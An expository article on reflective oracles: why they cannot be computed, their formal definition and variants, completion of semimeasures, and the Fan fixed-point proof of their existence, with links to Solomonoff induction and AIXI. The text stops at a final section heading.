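# Reflective oracles: why they cannot be computed, how they can be approached in the limit, and what separates them from agents with bounded computing time

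## Why an agent cannot simply compute what an equally powerful agent will do

In decision theory and the theory of artificial agents, a reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the output of computer programs, including programs that consult the device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* to describe agents that reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. The usual models of a perfectly rational agent cannot describe such agents, because they require the agent to be more powerful than everything it reasons about. This difficulty remains even when every agent has unlimited time and memory and a complete description of all the others.

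A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It follows fixed rules, has unlimited memory, and either halts with an output or runs forever. A probabilistic Turing machine can also flip fair coins as it runs, so on a given input it has some probability of outputting 1, some of outputting 0, and possibly some of never halting. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. An oracle is an imaginary black box that a machine can query. It answers in a single step, even when no program could compute the answer. A halting oracle, for example, solves the halting problem.

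### Two programs play Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar; otherwise the second player does. Fallenstein and colleagues make both players deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing time and give each the other's full source code, so neither has anything left to be uncertain about.

An agent can't always predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, because the opponent may be doing the same. Suppose the first program runs a copy of the second and plays the same side as the copy, while the second runs a copy of the first and plays the opposite side. The copy of the second program starts by simulating the first, which starts by simulating the second, and so on without end. No simulation ever returns a move, so neither program makes one.

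Analysing the opponent's code without running it, as a programmer does when spotting an endless loop, fails as well, whatever the method of analysis. Both programs are deterministic, so if they both move, their moves either match or differ. If they match, the second program cannot have predicted the first correctly, since it would then have played the other side. If they differ, the first cannot have predicted the second correctly, since it would then have matched its move. At least one of the two must therefore predict wrongly or give no answer. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, made the same distinction. He wrote that a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program from its text) can predict the opposing machines, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

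Game theory has a standard reply, which is to let the players randomise. If each plays heads with probability ½, neither can gain by doing anything else, and such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. A coin-flipping machine can certainly play this way. But it plays ½ because a programmer wrote ½ into it, and the prediction of the opponent has dropped out of the story. If the programs are to arrive at their probabilities by modelling and running each other, the infinite loop returns, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out. Classical game theory avoids the loop by listing the players separately from the rest of the world and treating them by special rules, although real players are physical objects like any other. (With a reflective oracle, programs that do try to predict each other end up at the same half-and-half play.)

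### Programs that use their own source code

The argument so far assumes that a program can have access to its own source code, or that two programs can have access to each other's. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which shows how this is possible even though a text cannot quote itself in full without being longer than itself. For any computable procedure Q(x, y), where x is the text of a program and y is an input, there is a program p that does on every input y exactly what Q does on the pair (p, y). So a programmer can write "take the source code of this program and do the following with it", and a program with that behaviour exists.

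The construction is short. Let S(a, b) be the text of the program that results from taking a two-input program a and fixing its first input to b. Producing this text is mechanical editing. Let N be the program that, on inputs x and y, works out the text S(x, x) and then runs Q on (S(x, x), y). Now let p be S(N, N). Then

p(y) = N(N, y) = Q(S(N, N), y) = Q(p, y).

The program p contains instructions for rebuilding its own text, not a full copy of it. Coin flips and oracle calls are further instructions in that text, so the theorem also holds for machines that use them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the theorem to construct a machine that queries an oracle about itself, and almost every self-referential machine in the theory of reflective oracles depends on the same technique.

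The theorem lets us derive the contradiction in Matching Pennies with only one player. Suppose a program P always halts and, given the text of any program that outputs a bit, returns that bit. Let D be the program that obtains its own source code, runs P on it and outputs the other bit. D halts because P does, but P returns the wrong bit for D, so no such P exists.

This kind of argument is called diagonalisation. It assumes a method that covers every member of some class, then uses that method to build a member on which it fails. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the textbook case. If a program could list all computable functions that return a number for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃, …, then the function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be computable and always return a number. But g differs from each fᵢ at input i, so it is not on the list, and no such program can exist. The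 name comes from the table with a row for each function and a column for each input, where the values fᵢ(i) lie on the diagonal. Turing's result that no program can decide halting follows in the same way. If one could, another program could apply it to its own text, then loop forever if the answer was "halts" and halt if the answer was "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way.

The argument about D depends on the requirement that P always halt. A plain simulator is right about every program that outputs a bit. But if D is built from a simulator, D runs forever and never outputs a bit. The simulator never finishes either, but it hasn't made a wrong prediction. In general, a predictor run on the D built from it either runs forever or gives a wrong answer.

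### Why a halting oracle does not help

A machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary deterministic program, even one that may never halt. It queries the oracle about whether the program halts and, if so, runs the program and reads the output. In Matching Pennies, a player with a halting oracle would therefore beat every deterministic opponent that lacks one and eventually makes a move. This example is an elementary consequence, not a result from the literature.

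An agent with a halting oracle loses its advantage when its opponent has one too, because the oracle covers only ordinary programs and the opponent is no longer one. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with access to a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine with the same access. The earlier argument using the program D applies here too. Suppose some machine with the halting oracle always halts and correctly predicts every machine with the halting oracle that outputs a bit. Then let D, which also has the oracle, run that predictor on its own source code and output the opposite of the prediction. The predictor is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption.

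A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the halting oracle, but not about machines that use the stronger oracle itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which type B machines can answer questions about type A machines, type C machines can answer questions about types A and B, and no type can answer such questions about itself. Equally powerful agents are by definition of the same type, so giving both a stronger oracle would not let either compute what the other will do.

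Using a weaker oracle that need not show whether a program halts does not solve the problem by itself either. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that returns a program's output if it has one and may return either 0 or 1 if the program loops. If programs can query this oracle about programs of their own kind, one of them can query it about its own output and return the opposite, so any fixed answer is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes reflective oracles as meant to replace the whole ladder of oracles with one that covers the machines using it.

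### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known mathematical models of an ideal learner face the same problem. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence of bits by considering every program that could generate it. Each program of length ℓ gets weight 2^(−ℓ), programs that conflict with the bits seen so far are eliminated, and a weighted vote of the rest predicts the next bit. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the correct ones, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this convergence extremely fast. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It weighs all computable environments in the same way and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Both models share the defect of treating the world as computable when they are not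 computable themselves. Demski and Garrabrant write that the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the computable worlds that the first AIXI considers, so theorems that assume the true world is among them no longer apply.

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. It uses the same construction as program D, but applies it at every bit. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it assigns at most ½. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it.

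### Four levels of computability

Functions that are not computable range from those an algorithm can approximate quite well to those no algorithm can approach. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of computability for a function f.

| Level | What an algorithm can deliver | Example |
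|---|---|---|
| Computable | the exact value f(x) | whether the number x is prime |
| Estimable | for any k fixed in advance, a value within 1/k of f(x) | the square root of x |
| Lower semicomputable | values that never fall and converge to f(x), with no known bound on the remaining error | the probability that the coin-flipping program x ever halts |
| Limit computable | guesses that converge to f(x), with no way to know when a guess is good | whether the deterministic program x ever halts |

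Each level in the table contains the ones above it. For example, an estimable function is also lower semicomputable, because one can subtract 1/k from the k-th estimate, so that it cannot exceed the true value, and keep the largest result so far. Names vary between papers, and Leike and colleagues call estimable functions "computable". Being able to estimate a value does not always make it possible to compare it with a threshold. If f(x) is exactly ½, ever finer estimates approach ½ but never establish whether the value is ½ or slightly more.

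One can approximate the halting probability of a coin-flipping program from below by running it for k steps on each of the 2ᵏ possible sequences of k coin flips and recording the fraction of runs that have halted. As k grows, this fraction never falls, and it converges to the true probability. But if the fraction is 0.7 after a million steps, the true probability could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

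A procedure can start with the guess that a deterministic program does not halt, run the program, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. This does not contradict Turing's result, because while the program is still running, the procedure does not show whether the current guess is final. Halting already belongs to the lower semicomputable level, since the guess (0 for no, 1 for yes) can only go up. The question of whether exactly one of two given programs halts needs the last level, because the guess may go from no to yes when one program halts and back to no when the other does.

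Leike and Hutter compare a program that computes something in the limit to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary machine could not otherwise approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI is not limit computable, for two reasons. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and although either choice would then be fine, detecting the tie is hard. The second is that the usual definition of reward over an infinite future conditions on the environment never stopping. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable version by using a recursive definition instead and letting the agent settle for coming within some small ε of the best achievable reward.

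Solomonoff's predictor is a subtler case. The standard formulation widens the hypothesis class from computable distributions to lower semicomputable ones, including defective distributions whose total probability falls below 1 because the program behind them may stall. This wider class contains its own weighted mixture, so in one sense the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class. But the probability it gives to the next bit, given the bits so far, is in general only limit computable, so a world that reacts to the predictions, say by always producing the bit that the predictor rates less likely, is outside the class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) observes that the mismatch persists relative to any deterministic oracle A. A stronger oracle A′, which solves the halting problem for machines that use A, makes the old predictions computable. However, access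 to A′ also enlarges the hypothesis class, and A′ cannot compute the predictions of the best predictor for that larger class. The observation does not cover oracles that may answer at random.

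## What a reflective oracle is

A reflective oracle answers questions about the probabilities of a program's outputs, and it may answer some of them at random. These two features let it handle a program that does the opposite of whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle answers at random, the program's output is random too, and there may be a true statement about its probabilities even though nobody can predict the output.

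### The definition

A query (T, x, p) is the question of whether a probabilistic Turing machine T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p, where the threshold p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, and O(T, x, p) is the probability that it returns 1. T may query the same oracle while it runs, including about itself, so its output depends on both its own coin flips and the oracle's answers. Taking both into account, let λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0, respectively, on input x. They may add up to less than 1 because T may run forever.

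Leike and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query (T, x, p):

- If λ(1|x) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
- If λ(0|x) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

The two conditions can never both apply to the same query, because the two probabilities would then add up to more than 1. When neither applies, O(T, x, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.6 and runs forever with probability 0.1, the oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above 0.4. From 0.3 to 0.4, it may give any answer. The width of this range always equals the probability that the machine never halts. For a machine that always halts, the range is the single threshold p = λ(1|x).

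A machine's probabilities depend on the oracle's answers, which in turn have to fit the machine's probabilities. The definition is therefore like a system of equations with infinitely many unknowns O(T, x, p), and a reflective oracle is a solution. The two conditions do not provide a way to find a solution, but Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that one exists.

### A machine that does the opposite

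Let L be a machine that queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability above p, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem gives L access to its own source code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls L a "liar" machine, after the sentence "This sentence is false."

Let a = O(L, x, p). Since L outputs 0 exactly when the answer is 1, λ(0|x) = a and λ(1|x) = 1 − a.

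Suppose 1 − a > p. The first condition then requires a = 1, but then 1 − a = 0, which is not above p. So 1 − a ≤ p, which means a ≥ 1 − p.

Now suppose a > 1 − p. The second condition then requires a = 0, which is not above 1 − p. So a ≤ 1 − p as well, which leaves only a = 1 − p.

At p = ½, the oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability ½, and L outputs each bit half the time. Leike and colleagues give this case and note that every reflective oracle must answer this way. The general formula is a small extension of their example, not a published result. At p = ⅓, the oracle must answer 1 with probability ⅔, so L outputs 1 with probability ⅓. For any threshold p, L outputs 1 with probability exactly p, which is the case where the definition lets the oracle answer at random.

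This doesn't make L predictable. A program that uses one oracle answer to guess L's next bit at p = ½ is right only half the time. The diagonal argument still rules out a perfect predictor of single bits, but it doesn't apply to a reflective oracle, which gives correct information only about probabilities.

Each call to the oracle is independent of every other call, even when a machine repeats a query. Fallenstein and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and because of it a single number per query, the probability that the answer is 1, describes the oracle completely. As an illustration not taken from the literature, consider a program that runs L at p = ½, then makes L's query again and compares the new answer with L's output. With independent calls, the two bits agree half the time. If the oracle repeated its earlier answer, they would never agree, because L outputs the opposite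 of that answer. A complete description of the oracle would then also have to include how repeated answers are correlated.

A program that needs the same answer twice can store it. Kusum does this in a proof where one program supplies another with numerical estimates obtained from the oracle. The first program stores each estimate and returns it if the same request is repeated, so that all the estimates fit a single set of probabilities.

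### A machine that repeats the answer

Now let R be a machine that sends the same kind of query about itself but outputs the oracle's answer unchanged. Let a = O(R, x, p), so that λ(1|x) = a and λ(0|x) = 1 − a. If a is above p, the first condition requires a = 1. If a is below p, then 1 − a is above 1 − p, and the second condition requires a = 0. If a equals p, neither condition applies. So a can consistently be 0, p or 1. This calculation, too, comes directly from the definition, not from the literature.

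R is the counterpart of the sentence "this sentence is true", which we can call either true or false without contradiction. For p = ⅓, the oracle may always answer 0, always answer 1, or answer 1 a third of the time. This choice constrains its answers about R at other thresholds. If it always answers 1, R always outputs 1, so the oracle must also answer 1 when the threshold is 0.9. If it answers 1 a third of the time, it must answer 1 at every threshold below ⅓ and 0 at every threshold above ⅓. The outputs of other machines that query the oracle about R also depend on the choice. More than one oracle therefore satisfies the definition.

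### Machines that never halt

If a machine runs forever on input x, both λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) are 0. Neither condition applies at any threshold, so the oracle may answer anything. The two programs that try to play Matching Pennies by simulating each other run forever and never choose a side, so an oracle's answers about them contain no information about their choices. Giving them an oracle makes no difference unless they query it instead of simulating each other.

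The second condition cannot be replaced by the simpler requirement that the oracle answer 0 whenever λ(1|x) < p. The two are equivalent for machines that always halt, but no oracle can meet the simpler requirement for all machines. The following argument for this is derived here from the definition, not quoted from a source. Let M be a machine that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above ½. If the answer is 0, M outputs 1 and halts. If the answer is 1, M repeats the query until it gets a 0.

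Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. If a is less than 1, M eventually gets a 0 and outputs 1 with probability 1. The first condition then requires a = 1, a contradiction. If a is 1, M never gets a 0 and runs forever. Its probability of outputting 1 is 0, which is below ½, so the simpler rule would require a = 0, again a contradiction. The actual definition allows a = 1 because M never outputs 0 either.

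*Multibit reflective oracles*, an early post on machines with longer outputs, points out that an oracle cannot report which machines loop, because Turing's halting argument also applies to machines that query the oracle.

If the oracle returns 1 to the query (T, x, p), the second condition cannot have applied, so T outputs 0 with probability at most 1 − p. If it returns 0, the first condition cannot have applied, so T outputs 1 with probability at most p. An answer of 1 therefore does not guarantee that T ever outputs 1. M is an extreme case, since the oracle always answers 1 and M outputs nothing. For machines that always halt, an answer of 1 does show that T outputs 1 with probability at least p.

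### Completion

A machine that sometimes runs forever produces a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities whose total may fall below 1. A reflective oracle can turn it into a proper probability measure by assigning the missing probability to actual outputs. This process is called completion, and it uses a binary search over the threshold:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Query the oracle about T, with the midpoint of the interval as the threshold.
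3. If the answer is 1, keep the upper half. If it is 0, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat from step 2.

After n queries the interval has length 2^(−n), and in the limit it shrinks to a single point p\*. The upper end moves only to thresholds where the oracle answered 0, and none of these lie below λ(1|x). The lower end moves only to thresholds where it answered 1, and none of these lie above 1 − λ(0|x). So λ(1|x) ≤ p\* ≤ 1 − λ(0|x).

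For the machine with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, the first query is at ½, and the oracle must answer 0. The second is at ¼, and it must answer 1. The third is at 0.375, which is in the gap, so either answer is allowed. Suppose the oracle answers 1 half the time at 0.375 and always answers 0 elsewhere in the gap. If the third answer is 1, all later answers are 0 and the search converges to 0.375. If the third answer is 0, the search converges to 0.3. So p\* is random, and Leike and colleagues take its average as the completed probability of outputting 1. The average is 0.3375, which leaves 0.6625 for outputting 0. Of the missing 0.1, the oracle has assigned 0.0375 to output 1 and 0.0625 to output 0.

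Completion never lowers the probability of an output, and it doesn't change the output probabilities of a machine that always halts. The liar machine at p = ½ shows why the oracle's random answers don't affect this second result. The search begins at ½, where the oracle answers at random. If the answer is 1, all later thresholds are above ½ and the oracle answers 0 to each of them. If the answer is 0, all later thresholds are below ½ and the oracle answers 1. Either way, the search converges to ½, the machine's probability of outputting 1.

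The gain is larger for sequences. A machine can generate a long string of bits if we run it repeatedly, each time with the bits so far as input. The probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. If the machine runs forever with probability 0.1 at every step, all strings of ten bits together have probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and the total goes to 0 as the strings get longer. After completion, the total is 1 at every length. Completion never lowers a factor in the product, so every string has at least its old probability.

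Wyeth and colleagues give a program that samples from the completed distribution using the original oracle. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while it runs the search. Once it has enough digits to determine whether the number lies below or above p\*, it outputs 1 if the number is below and 0 if it is above. The program halts with probability 1, and its probability of outputting 1 is the average value of p\*. A second binary search, run on the sampling program, finds that average to any desired precision. Because the sampling program halts with probability 1, its crossover point is not random, so the second search converges to the right number every time.

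One can also find the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a given query. A program that sends the query and outputs the answer always halts, so a search on that program recovers the probability. The sources do not spell out this simple step either. A machine's completed probabilities are available to machines of the same kind, unlike the best predictor's probabilities under a deterministic oracle.

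Wyeth and colleagues point out that completion depends on the machine and not only on its semimeasure, so the oracle can complete two machines with identical output probabilities differently. For example, it could complete one machine that loops forever to "always 1" and another to "always 0". This qualifies Leike and colleagues' description of completion as consistent, in the sense that machines that run other machines are completed in the same way. A program that simulates a looping machine step by step is a different machine from the one it simulates, so the oracle may complete the two differently. But if the program samples from the looping machine's completion through the oracle, it always halts, and its probabilities match that completion exactly.

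### How the definition has changed

The main definition of Fallenstein and colleagues covers only machines that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. Its queries have no separate input x, because a programmer can build the input into the machine. For these machines, the oracle must answer 1 if the probability of outputting 1 is above p and 0 if it is below p, and it may answer at random only when the two are equal. This is enough for the agents in their paper, which choose an action by making a single oracle call and therefore always halt. Whether a machine halts can depend on the oracle, so one can't list the permitted queries before choosing an oracle. For example, M, which keeps querying the oracle until it gets a 0, is covered if the oracle sometimes answers 0 but not if it always answers 1.

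The same paper describes an extension to machines that may never halt. Fallenstein and colleagues had Solomonoff induction in mind, where a randomly chosen program may stall after a few bits. In this extension, the oracle must answer 0 if the probability of not outputting 0, which includes the probability of running forever, is below p. This is the same as Leike and colleagues' second condition.

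In their existence proof, each machine gets a single crossover value q, somewhere between λ(1|x) and 1 − λ(0|x). The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it. Leike and colleagues do not require this. Under their definition, the answers can vary freely across the whole gap and need not fall from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises. For a machine that never halts, the oracle might always answer 0 at the threshold 0.2 and always answer 1 at 0.7, as if the machine's probability were both at most 0.2 and at least 0.7. This is allowed because the machine produces no output for the answers to contradict. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the extra freedom slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable. It also means that the binary search can end at different points on different runs.

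Wyeth and colleagues restore the single crossover value and call an oracle that has one a step reflective oracle. The name fits because the oracle's answers drop from 1 to 0 in one step as the threshold rises. The completed probability of outputting 1 is the crossover value q, with no averaging. In the earlier example, an oracle with q = 0.35 completes the machine's probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65 on every run. For machines with two possible outputs, every step reflective oracle also satisfies the definition of Leike and colleagues, but the converse is false, as the disorderly answers at 0.2 and 0.7 show. Kusum and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* later use the step version.

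| Definition | Machines it covers | Where the oracle may answer at random | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues, main definition | those that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1 | only at p = λ(1\|x) | agents and games in which every program halts |
| Leike and colleagues | all, with outputs 0 and 1 | anywhere from λ(1\|x) to 1 − λ(0\|x) | a simpler proof of limit computability |
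| Wyeth and colleagues, step version | all, with any finite set of output symbols | only at the crossover value for the symbol in question | completion without averaging, and larger alphabets |

All three definitions impose the same conditions for machines that always halt and output 0 or 1. They differ only in what they let the oracle do with the probability that a machine produces no valid output.

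### More than two output symbols

Agents usually have more than two actions and observe more than one bit at a time. One solution, described in the short post *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, is to encode everything in bits. The machine receives the history so far and the bits of the next observation that are already fixed, and it outputs the following bit. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, rock could be 0, paper 10 and scissors 11. The probability of scissors is then the probability that the first bit is 1, times the probability that the second bit is 1 given that the first was. Leike and colleagues also encode observations and rewards in binary.

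Larger alphabets are therefore not strictly necessary, but Wyeth and colleagues use them to make the proofs more rigorous and elegant. Each query to their oracle also includes an output symbol, so one can ask separately whether a machine plays rock, paper or scissors with probability above p. If the oracle had complete freedom in the gap, it could answer yes to all three questions at p = 0.9 for a machine that never halts. The three probabilities would then add up to at least 2.7, so they could not form a probability distribution. This problem never arises with only two symbols, because one can define the completed probability of symbol 0 as one minus that of symbol 1.

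The step version rules this out by tying the crossover values together. For every machine T and input x there must be one number q_α for each output symbol α, such that:

- q_α is at least λ(α|x), the probability that T actually outputs α;
- the numbers q_α add up to exactly 1;
- for the query about symbol α, the oracle answers 1 whenever p < q_α and 0 whenever p > q_α.

Suppose a machine plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.2 and scissors with 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle may set the crossover values to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or give all of the missing 0.2 to rock, for values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It may not use 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, because they add up to 1.1, even though each value would be acceptable alone.

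Machines may also use different alphabets. Two players may have different sets of moves, and an environment outputs observations and rewards where a player outputs actions. Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle for all the alphabets. They divide the symbols into types, such as moves and observations, and require the crossover values to add up to 1 within each type. If each alphabet had its own oracle, each oracle would have to answer queries about machines that use the others, since a player's program may query the oracle about the environment, whose program may in turn query it about the player. With the single oracle, a query about the symbol "rock" concerns a move, so the oracle completes the machine's output to a distribution over moves. If the machine outputs an observation instead, the oracle redistributes that probability among the moves, just as it does when the machine never halts.

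## Why reflective oracles exist, and why there are many of them

The definition of a reflective oracle is circular, so the proof that one exists relies on a fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of a rule is a value that the rule sends to itself. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the definition into a rule for correcting guesses about the oracle. The rule's fixed points are the guesses that need no correction, and these are the reflective oracles. A theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1952 guarantees that at least one exists.

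### The argument for a single query

Take the liar machine L, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about L, with the threshold ½. Guess that the oracle answers 1 with probability a. Then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, and the definition determines which answer probabilities a′ would be correct for a machine that behaves this way:

- If a < ½, only a′ = 1 is correct.
- If a > ½, only a′ = 0 is correct.
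- If a = ½, any a′ from 0 to 1 is correct.

On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and a′ on the vertical axis, this rule is an unbroken path. It runs along the top until a = ½, drops straight down, and continues along the bottom. A consistent guess is a point where the path meets the diagonal a′ = a. The diagonal starts below the path and ends above it, so it must cross the path, and it does so on the vertical segment at a = ½.

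If the oracle had to answer deterministically, only the two end points of that segment would remain, and the diagonal would pass between them. Flipping a fair coin at every threshold wouldn't be enough either, because the same machine with the threshold ⅓ needs an oracle that answers 1 with probability ⅔. The oracle must therefore be free to use any probability.

For R, the machine that outputs the oracle's answer unchanged, the path runs along the bottom as far as p, rises to the top, and continues along the top. The diagonal meets the path at 0, p and 1, the three consistent answers found earlier.

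### Two tables and one round of corrections

To handle all machines at once, the proof replaces the number a with two infinite tables. The first, called query, has an entry for each machine T and threshold p, which gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second, called eval, has an entry for each machine, which gives a proposed completed probability that the machine outputs 1. A "machine" here includes the current contents of its tapes, input included, so a program halfway through a run counts as a separate machine with its own entries.

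Given an old pair of tables, the following rules determine which new pairs are acceptable. A prime marks a new entry.

| New entry | What the old tables require |
|---|---|
| query′(T, p) | 1 if eval(T) > p, 0 if eval(T) < p, anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal |
| eval′(T), if T halts with output 1 or 0 | 1 or 0, respectively |
| eval′(T), if T halts with any other output | anything from 0 to 1 |
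| eval′(T), if T takes an ordinary step to state N | eval(N) |
| eval′(T), if T flips a fair coin and moves to N or N′ | ½ eval(N) + ½ eval(N′) |
| eval′(T), if T makes the query (M, p) and moves to N on answer 0 or N′ on answer 1 | (1 − q) eval(N) + q eval(N′), where q = query(M, p) |

In the terminology of *Multibit reflective oracles*, an acceptable new pair "reflects" the old one, and an oracle is reflective if it reflects itself.

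Each rule looks only one step ahead, but a pair of tables that reflects itself is correct about entire runs. To see this, take any number of steps t. The claim is that eval(T) is at least the probability that T outputs 1 within t steps, and at most one minus the probability that T outputs 0 within t steps. For t = 0, this says only that eval(T) lies between 0 and 1. If the claim holds for t steps from every state, it also holds for t + 1, because eval(T) is a weighted average of the entries for the states that T can reach in one step. As t grows, the bounds become

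λ(1|x) ≤ eval(T) ≤ 1 − λ(0|x).

Here eval(T) is the crossover value of the step version. If λ(1|x) > p, then eval(T) > p and the oracle always answers 1. If λ(0|x) > 1 − p, then eval(T) < p and the oracle always answers 0. These are the two conditions in the definition.

When a deterministic program loops forever, the rules require all the states it passes through to have the same eval entry. Since the program never reaches a halting state, nothing determines the value of that entry.

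### The conditions of Fan's theorem

Fan's theorem extends a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to spaces of infinitely many dimensions. If a rule assigns to every point of a space a set of points in the same space, then under certain conditions on the space and the rule, some point belongs to its own set. Here the points are pairs of tables, and the set assigned to a pair contains all the pairs that reflect it.

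The space must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two points is also in the space. It is convex because averaging two pairs of tables entry by entry keeps every entry between 0 and 1. The space of deterministic oracles would not be convex, because their query tables contain only zeros and ones.

The space must also be compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of table pairs has a subsequence in which each entry converges to a limit between 0 and 1. A single entry has this property because its values lie in the interval from 0 to 1, and Tychonoff's theorem extends the property to infinitely many entries.

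Next, the set assigned to each pair must be non-empty, closed and convex. The rules depend only on the old tables, so each new entry is either a single required number or free to take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the other new entries are. The rules therefore never conflict, and an acceptable pair always exists. The set is closed and convex because limits and weighted averages of acceptable pairs are also acceptable. It would not be convex if the rule for eval(T) = p allowed only the answers 0 and 1.

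The last condition is that the rule has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of old pairs converges, and a sequence of new pairs acceptable for them also converges, then the limit of the new pairs is acceptable for the limit of the old pairs. The rules for eval′ consist of sums and products, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, if the limit of the old entries for T is above p, then from some point on the old entries are above p and the new answers are 1, so the limit of the new answers is also 1. The case below p is symmetrical.

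If the limit is exactly p, the old entries may have approached it from above, with every answer equal to 1, or from below, with every answer equal to 0. The closed graph condition therefore requires both answers to be acceptable at the threshold, and convexity requires the same of every probability between them. These acceptable values form the vertical segment in the one-query graph.

Fan stated the last condition in a different form, called upper semicontinuity. In a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles*, Cole Wyeth pointed out that checking sequences is enough only if the space has a suitable notion of distance. This space has one because the tables have countably many entries. Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their version of the proof.

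The proof also extends to larger alphabets, where each eval entry is a probability distribution over output symbols. A weighted average of distributions is again a distribution, so the rules can still always be satisfied. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses two tables and Fan's theorem to prove that a related oracle exists. This oracle's answers must match the predictions of a universal learner that itself uses the oracle.

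### Why the proof is not a recipe

It might seem possible to find a reflective oracle by starting with arbitrary tables and applying the rules until nothing changes. The liar machine shows why this can fail. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to L's query at the threshold ½, and let e be the eval entry for L. One round replaces q with 1 if e > ½ and with 0 if e < ½, and it replaces e with 1 − q. Starting from q = 0 and e = 0, the successive pairs (q, e) are

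(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), …

The corrections go round in a circle and never reach the fixed point (½, ½). This small calculation does not come from the literature.

Fan's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no method for finding one. Wyeth and colleagues recall that, after the original proof, it seemed the completed probabilities might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. This hierarchy classifies functions by how complex an arithmetic formula must be to define them, and the limit-computable functions are near the bottom. Leike and colleagues later found a search that converges to a reflective oracle, though they still use the existence theorem to show that the search never runs out of candidates. Fallenstein and colleagues obtain the answers to certain finite sets of queries from the equilibria of a game.

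### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a stronger result than existence: for any set of queries, and any choice of answer probabilities for all other queries, there is an oracle that has those probabilities and satisfies the reflective conditions on the set. They change the existence proof only in the rule for queries outside the set, which now requires the chosen probability. A single number is a closed and convex set, so Fan's theorem still applies.

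However, the fixed answers themselves may be wrong. For example, let S be a machine that outputs 1 and halts. Let T be a machine that queries the oracle on whether S outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the answer. Suppose we fix all the answers about T at 0. The extended oracle must answer 1 to T's query about S, so T always outputs 1, and the fixed answers are false.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing answers only for a closed set of machines, meaning a set whose machines query the oracle only about machines in the set. If the fixed answers are consistent within the set, extending the oracle can't make them wrong, because no machine in the set uses the new answers. The extended oracle is then reflective on all queries. They compare this to linear algebra, where any linearly independent set of vectors extends to a basis.

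The machine R queries the oracle only about itself, so the set containing only R is closed. Each of R's three consistent answers therefore extends to a complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues similarly use their extension theorem to show that, for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game, some reflective oracle leads the players to that equilibrium.

Since there are many reflective oracles, it matters whether all agents use the same one. Two oracles can both satisfy the definition even if one always answers 1 about R and the other always answers 0. An agent using the first would be wrong about a copy of R running with the second. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within a single mind.

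### Every measure is computable from some reflective oracle

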